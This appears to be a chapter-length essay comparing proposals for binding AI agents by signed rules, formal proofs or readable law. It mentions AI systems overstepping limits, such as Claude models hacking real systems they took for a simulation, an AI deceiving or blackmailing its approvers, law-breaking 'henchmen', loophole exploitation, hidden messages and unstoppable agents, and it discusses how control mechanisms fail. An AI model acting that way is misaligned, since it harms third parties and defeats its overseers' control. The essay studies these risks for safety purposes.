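All of these engines let somebody change the rules, so there needs to be a way to establish later which rules applied. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a system for this called AgentBound. The agent's owner cryptographically signs each version of the rules, and any change to a signed version leaves a trace. For every action, the system issues a signed receipt that identifies the version in force, so an auditor can repeat the decision later.

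A published version is therefore as fixed as a smart contract's code, but it does not stay in force forever. Suppose version 3 lets the purchasing agent spend $500 a day, and at noon the owner signs version 4 with a limit of $300. If the agent starts a new round of work every hour, the noon round may finish under version 3, but the one o'clock round uses version 4. The owner can also withdraw the agent's authority altogether. Old versions of Uniswap, by contrast, keep running after a new one is released.

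The arrangement shares the main weakness of upgradeable contracts, since anyone who steals the owner's signing key can sign a version 5 with no limit. Kaul and colleagues assume the keys stay safe. They have published a plan for testing AgentBound but no results.

AgentBound can also return "review", which holds an action until a person approves it. Whether this would help with the burst pipe and the $800 plumber depends on where the company had put the $500 limit. If the limit were part of the authority delegated to the agent, no later approval could release the payment, because AgentBound always applies the strictest verdict. If the company had instead made $500 the threshold for review, the duty manager could approve the payment, but it would be held until the manager woke up.

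## Proposals to bind AI by proof or by law it can read

A policy engine has to determine whether an action obeys the rules, so its rules have to be easy to check. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose giving the hard part of that work to the AI. Their "provable contracts" would carry out an AI's action only if the AI supplied a mathematical proof that the action obeys the rules. They describe the idea as a generalisation of smart contracts, extended from payments to drones, robots, computer chips and machines that make DNA. A rival proposal relies on AI's ability to read ordinary legal language, so nobody would have to translate the law into code first.

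### A proof with every action

Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* sets out the procedure. Suppose a company wants an AI to write a program that tidies customers' folders, and the program must never delete a file:

1. **Rule.** People state the requirement in a formal language such as Lean: for every possible folder, each file that exists before the program runs still exists afterwards.
2. **Proposal.** The AI submits its program together with a proof that the statement is true of it.
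3. **Check.** A small piece of software goes through the proof and confirms that each line follows from earlier ones.
4. **Execution.** If every line passes, the contract runs the program. Otherwise nothing happens.

A proof covers every arrangement of files, while testing the program on a thousand folders could miss an arrangement that makes it fail. Nobody has to trust the AI, because an invalid proof fails the check whatever the AI's motives.

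The method depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can quickly check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a complete proof checker written in 300 lines of Python, and Omohundro's essay mentions one of 708 lines. People would need to understand the rule and the checker, but not the proof.

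An attacker who can't fake a proof might tamper with the machine that checks it. Provable contracts would therefore run on secure hardware, such as chips that delete their secret keys when sensors detect tampering, or on a blockchain. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that he uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics rule out the harm, not that a judge would be persuaded. He and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

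Provable contracts can be made revocable. "Provable meta-contracts" would govern changes to other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro also describe chips that need a steady supply of expiring digital tokens, so that whoever issues the tokens can shut down an AI by withholding them. Both mechanisms have the same problem as the upgrade and pause keys on smart contracts, because an attacker who controls the votes or the token supply controls the AI. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with the tamper sensors, which someone can set off on purpose to disable the device.

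### Rules in advance instead of case-by-case approval

Regulators often propose keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves what an AI does. Omohundro calls this ineffective and potentially dangerous because people think too slowly and take in too little information to control a complex AI system, and because an AI could deceive, bribe or blackmail the person who approves its actions. He prefers "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people write the rules in advance and machines apply them.

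The first reason is strong. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the review takes almost 28 hours. The second reason applies to rule-writers as well, although they are harder to corrupt than a lone reviewer because they can take months and show their drafts to many people. But a bad rule, unlike a single bad approval, lets through every action of that kind until somebody changes it. Omohundro also expects AI tools to help draft the contracts, which would put an AI with a reason to want a loophole in a good position to create one.

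### What better theorem provers leave unsolved

In 2023 this approach clearly lacked an AI that could find the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system from the previous year that could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a large collection, and they answered the objection that full automation would take decades. That objection is much weaker now. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, with a formal version for Lean, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Companies may use far more computing power on a famous problem than an agent could use on each payment, but most of the proofs an agent would need are also far easier.

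Mathematicians agreed on exactly what the Unique Games Conjecture states without first having a proof, but there is no such agreement on what "do not harm people" means. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that proofs can do a lot of good before anyone solves that problem, because some important rules are easy to state. One of their examples is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Their answer is reasonable, though a thief with a stolen password would satisfy even that rule.

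The other unsolved part is describing the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, divides the task into three components. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions will cause, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

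Suppose a drone must stay at least 50 metres from people. Its own position may be off by five metres and its estimate of a person's position by three, so the contract requires a measured distance of at least 58 metres:

| Measured distance | Possible true distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 62 to 78 m | Fly |
| 58 m | 50 to 66 m | Fly |
| 55 m | 47 to 63 m | Refuse, though the drone is probably far enough away |
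| No person detected | Unknown, if someone is behind a hedge | Fly |

The first three rows show that a model can support a guarantee without being exact if its margins of error are wide enough. In the last row, the proof is valid but starts from a false premise. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend several sensors that check one another, which would help unless the hedge blocks them all.

A proof about a program normally assumes that computer memory keeps whatever the program stores there. Omohundro gives a real example of this premise failing. On some memory chips, certain patterns of access flip bits that the program never touched, and attackers can exploit this. Omohundro proposes requiring code that provably avoids those patterns. This works once the effect is known, but older proofs did not protect against it, even though they were flawless.

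A system with a safety proof can still be attacked through something the formal model leaves out. This weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They reason that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. That is correct about the computer as the model describes it.

### The dispute over DNA machines

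The 2023 paper describes terrorists who use AI to design a virus and have a laboratory make its DNA. Under the proposal, DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replied that this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification. He objects that world models do not solve the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

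Omohundro replied in the comments on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a biosafety board, rather than the machine, could decide which DNA sequences are safe. The board would approve a list, and the contract would only ensure that no AI could make anything else. This is far more feasible than what the paper appeared to promise, because the software only has to compare a sequence with a list, but it leaves the difficult judgement to the board. The list would also need a rule about combinations, since someone might order several approved pieces and join them. A spending limit has the same weakness if an agent can split one payment in two.

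Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, offered a different answer. She suggested that one could show a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus would count as unable to infect people. The test is deliberately cautious and would reject some useful gene therapies. It also would not cover DNA that codes for a toxin. Ammann accepts that her wider plan for protection against dangerous biology is beyond current capabilities.

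She also says the approach suits power grids, supply chains and software security, which people understand well enough to model, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify what is safe. For problems with a single correct answer, she describes a way to stop an untrusted AI from hiding messages in its output. The AI has to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information.

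Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates describe narrow, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but talk about near-future AI in general when they argue that the work is important. He called the programme "vaporware" and added that monitoring a system while it runs, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. Another commenter thought it unfair to demand a working system less than a year after the 2024 paper.

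The first objection is accurate about the 2023 paper, which suggests that requiring a proof could ensure an AI never lies or invents bioweapons. It is less fair to Ammann, who describes her aim as safety engineering for a certain level of AI. The point about monitoring is too strict, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is still worth having if something checks them. Aircraft designers, for example, prove things about their software and also install warning lights.

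A theoretical result also suggests that strict guarantees limit what a system can do. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds that strict definitions of safety and trust are in fundamental tension with the requirement that a system match or exceed human capabilities. The result doesn't rule out systems that meet looser definitions. In practice, an agent that may act only with a proof will sometimes have to skip a harmless action because it can't prove the action is harmless.

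### The vase in the robot's path

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield explain why precise rules for AI will always have gaps. They compare an AI's instructions to a contract, which economists call complete if it specifies what should happen in every situation. Real contracts are almost never complete, partly because of the drafting costs that Sklaroff described and partly because a court may be unable to verify what happened. Even a contract as simple as "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

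Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because nobody mentioned vases. A human worker with the same written instructions would walk around it. The worker's contract includes implied terms from law and custom, and a worker who broke the vase could lose money, a job or some self-respect.

If a provable contract lists what the robot must not do and omits vases, the robot can prove that it obeys every rule and still break the vase. If the contract instead lists the only things the robot may do, such as moving along an empty path, the robot stops at the vase. Stopping is usually the better mistake, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case the vase wouldn't matter.

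Adding precise rules can even make behaviour worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on employment contracts which found that strong rewards for measurable work draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, will spend less time on creative problem-solving. A self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may neglect courtesy to other drivers, which is harder to measure, so its designer may do better to reward speed less. Similarly, if an AI bound by a provable contract were rewarded for results, it would look for gains in whatever the formal rules leave out.

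Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to fill the gaps in their instructions as people do, by consulting outside norms. They consider loading a fixed set of values into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. No AI could consult outside norms like this in 2018. A current language model can easily explain why a worker should avoid the vase, but unlike the worker, it may have no incentive to avoid it.

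### Agents that nobody can stop

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, June 2026), a survey by the research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), describes AI agents as "less responsive than humans to underspecified rules". Human lawyers usually know without being told that invented citations will ruin an argument, but an AI lawyer has to be trained not to invent them. The survey therefore suggests borrowing from blockchains, which use cryptography to make some kinds of misconduct impossible and financial penalties to make others expensive.

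It also warns that combining AI with blockchains could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". Blockchains are built to keep working even when some of their operators try to block a user. This is valuable if the blockchain runs a gatekeeper that an AI wants to disable, but harmful if it runs something the AI depends on. A bank can freeze a runaway agent's account, but on many blockchains nobody can freeze an address, so the agent could keep paying for computing power until its money ran out.

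Coin Insider reports that the survey rejects the popular claim that owning a cryptocurrency wallet is enough to make an agent independent. A large language model also needs powerful computers that somebody owns and can switch off. An agent would become hard to stop only if it could move between many computer owners who did not know or care what they were running. The survey calls for research into which of these threats are realistic.

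People who want to use provable contracts should therefore decide which part, if any, should be irrevocable. A bad rule does limited damage if the checker is irrevocable but the owner can unplug the AI. If the AI's own code and money are in irrevocable contracts, the same rule could leave everyone unable to intervene, like the owners of the frozen Parity wallets. The expiring tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro describe have a safer default, because the AI stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission.

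### AI that obeys laws it can read

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents should obey a broad range of existing law, as people do, and that the law should impose duties on the agents directly without giving them rights. It argues that nobody has to translate the law for these agents first, because frontier AI systems can now interpret ordinary legal words "with some reliability" and can look up statutes and cases or consult a lawyer when a question is hard. Earlier scholars imagined programmers hard-coding a few legal constraints because computers could not interpret such words.

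The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that serves the user. A henchman would often obey the law, just as a drug smuggler obeys traffic laws because a speeding ticket could lead the police to the drugs. But it would commit a crime that was profitable and hard to detect. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments, because an obedient AI workforce would carry out illegal orders that human officials can refuse. For the riskiest uses, they would require evidence, rather than formal proof, that an agent is law-following before anyone may deploy it.

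They care most about core criminal and constitutional law and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They think an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may turn out to be illegal. Human professionals take such risks all the time because the law is often uncertain.

The proposal handles open texture, the uncertainty over whether an ordinary word covers a borderline case, much better than code can. An agent that has read the company's instruction to spend "up to $500 a day" except "in an emergency" can recognise a burst pipe as an emergency without a flag from the duty manager. But hard-coded rules did more than make up for machines' inability to read, because they apply whether or not the machine is inclined to follow them. An agent that can read a law will not necessarily obey it, and O'Keefe and colleagues rely on AI alignment research to supply the motivation.

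### Asking the same question twice

People who deal with an agent that interprets rules need to know whether it will interpret them consistently. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading models 500 questions based on real court cases and asked which side should win. Even with settings chosen to make its answers as predictable as possible, a model sometimes picked a different side when asked the identical question again. The study used hard questions and tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation, so it doesn't establish how often current models give inconsistent answers about simple rules.

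Judges disagree too, and higher courts exist partly to settle their disagreements. An agent's inconsistency is easier to exploit because asking again takes almost no effort. If an agent refuses an improper request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who submits the request 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A deterministic rule would give the same answer every time, whether right or wrong.

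An operator can reduce the problem by recording the first answer and applying it to later requests that are essentially the same. This amounts to a system of precedent, and someone has to decide which requests are the same. It also needs a policy for when the company replaces the model, since the new one may interpret the rule differently.

### Hacking that the models took for a simulation

An agent also has to get the facts right before it can apply any law. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly,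 but it found no attempt to conceal anything.

Better knowledge of computer crime law would probably not have prevented this. Breaking into a practice system with permission is legal, so a model that mistakes a stranger's system for one can reason correctly about the statute and still violate it. A law-following agent would need to be suspicious of such a belief, especially when it makes the task easier. O'Keefe and colleagues' idea that an agent may take some legal risk makes this harder, because the agent has to estimate that risk from facts it may have misjudged.

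The incidents do not favour fixed rules outright either. Isolation from the internet is a fixed rule, and it failed because somebody set it up wrongly.

### Loopholes in the statute book

An agent could also get the facts right and obey every law but still defeat the purpose of one. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) borrows its term from computer security, where a "zero-day" is a flaw the defenders do not yet know about. The paper defines a legal zero-day as a new discovery about how laws work that has an immediate effect without waiting for a court, originates outside the legal system, causes serious disruption and takes weeks or months to fix.

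Sadler and Sherburn's main example is from 2017, when Australians noticed that several members of Parliament were dual citizens. The constitution had barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901, but foreign citizenship laws had made some politicians citizens of other countries without their knowledge. The discovery unseated the deputy prime minister, threatened the government's majority and, they say, disrupted government for about 18 months. No AI was involved, but they worry that a capable AI could collect such flaws and use them to invalidate a safety law or paralyse a regulator.

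To measure the ability, lawyers took real legislation and made a small change that looked harmless but broke something important. In one case they narrowed a few definitions so that the law no longer covered conduct it was meant to forbid. The models received both versions and had to find the problem. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) reports nine of these puzzles, from four countries.

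The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw in 10% of attempts, and the worst in 1.85%. Four of the puzzles went unsolved. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models. One of the six, OpenAI's o3, also graded the answers, though its grades matched the lawyers' on all 25 answers they had marked. The models date from the first half of 2025 and had no search tools. The lawyers had also shortened the legislation, which made the task easier than searching a real statute book. AI agents improved quickly at exploiting smart contracts in 2026, so low scores from 2025 are little reassurance about newer models.

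Legal loopholes are harder to test than attacks on smart contracts, which an agent can try out in simulation. A legal argument usually has to convince a judge, who can read a badly drafted definition in light of the law's purpose. Sadler and Sherburn's definition deliberately excludes flaws that need a court's help to exploit, so it covers the cases in which a judge would intervene too late. Diakopoulos recommends that governments use language models to search existing laws and new bills for such flaws. A parliament can repair any it finds, though rarely within a day.

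The difficulty for law-following AI is deciding what counts as following the law when a definition has a loophole. An agent that follows the text may exploit the loophole, as the DAO's attacker did. If it follows the law's purpose instead, it has to decide what that purpose was, and a user may reasonably object when it refuses to do something legal. Human lawyers face the same choice, and they are allowed to use many loopholes.

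### Judgement inside a fixed limit

The two proposals can work together, since the strengths of each cover some weaknesses of the other. Take the purchasing agent again. One company gives it a fixed limit of $500 with no exceptions, another lets a model interpret the emergency clause, and a third lets the model interpret the clause but has ordinary software block anything that would take the day's spending above $2,000:

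| Request | Fixed limit of $500 | Model's judgement alone | Judgement up to $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 for a plumber during a flood | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| $1,500 to a fraudster who invents an emergency | Blocked | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| $40,000 to the same fraudster | Blocked | Depends on the model | Blocked |
| $3,000 for a real emergency repair | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

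The third company can lose at most $2,000 a day to a mistake by the model, assuming the agent has no other way to pay. Somebody still has to choose that limit, and the last row shows the downside of that choice.

Ammann describes a more sophisticated version from control engineering, in which a complex controller runs the system while a simple, well-understood one stands by. The software only has to prove that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next step or two, not that everything the complex one does is safe. For example, a capable AI could fly a delivery drone as long as a basic autopilot could still land it from wherever the AI was about to take it. If the AI headed somewhere the autopilot couldn't handle, the autopilot would take over first. This works for systems that have a safe state to return to, but there usually isn't one after a payment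 to a thief.

Two safeguards also protect less than they seem to if they can fail together. Suppose a fixed rule and a model each miss 10% of harmful actions, and either can block an action on its own. Only 1% of harmful actions get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do if they miss the same cases. In Anthropic's incidents, the testers presumably told the models they were in a simulation because the testers believed the network was closed. The same mistaken belief would then have weakened both safeguards. Using two safeguards can also block more legitimate actions. If each wrongly blocks 5% of them, together they can block almost 10%.

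O'Keefe and colleagues mention that the approaches could also be combined by using technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. With the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, a data centre's chips could run only agents that have a signed certificate showing they passed tests of obedience to the law. The chips could verify the signature exactly, but the examiners would still have to judge whether an agent that obeyed the law in their tests would keep obeying it afterwards.
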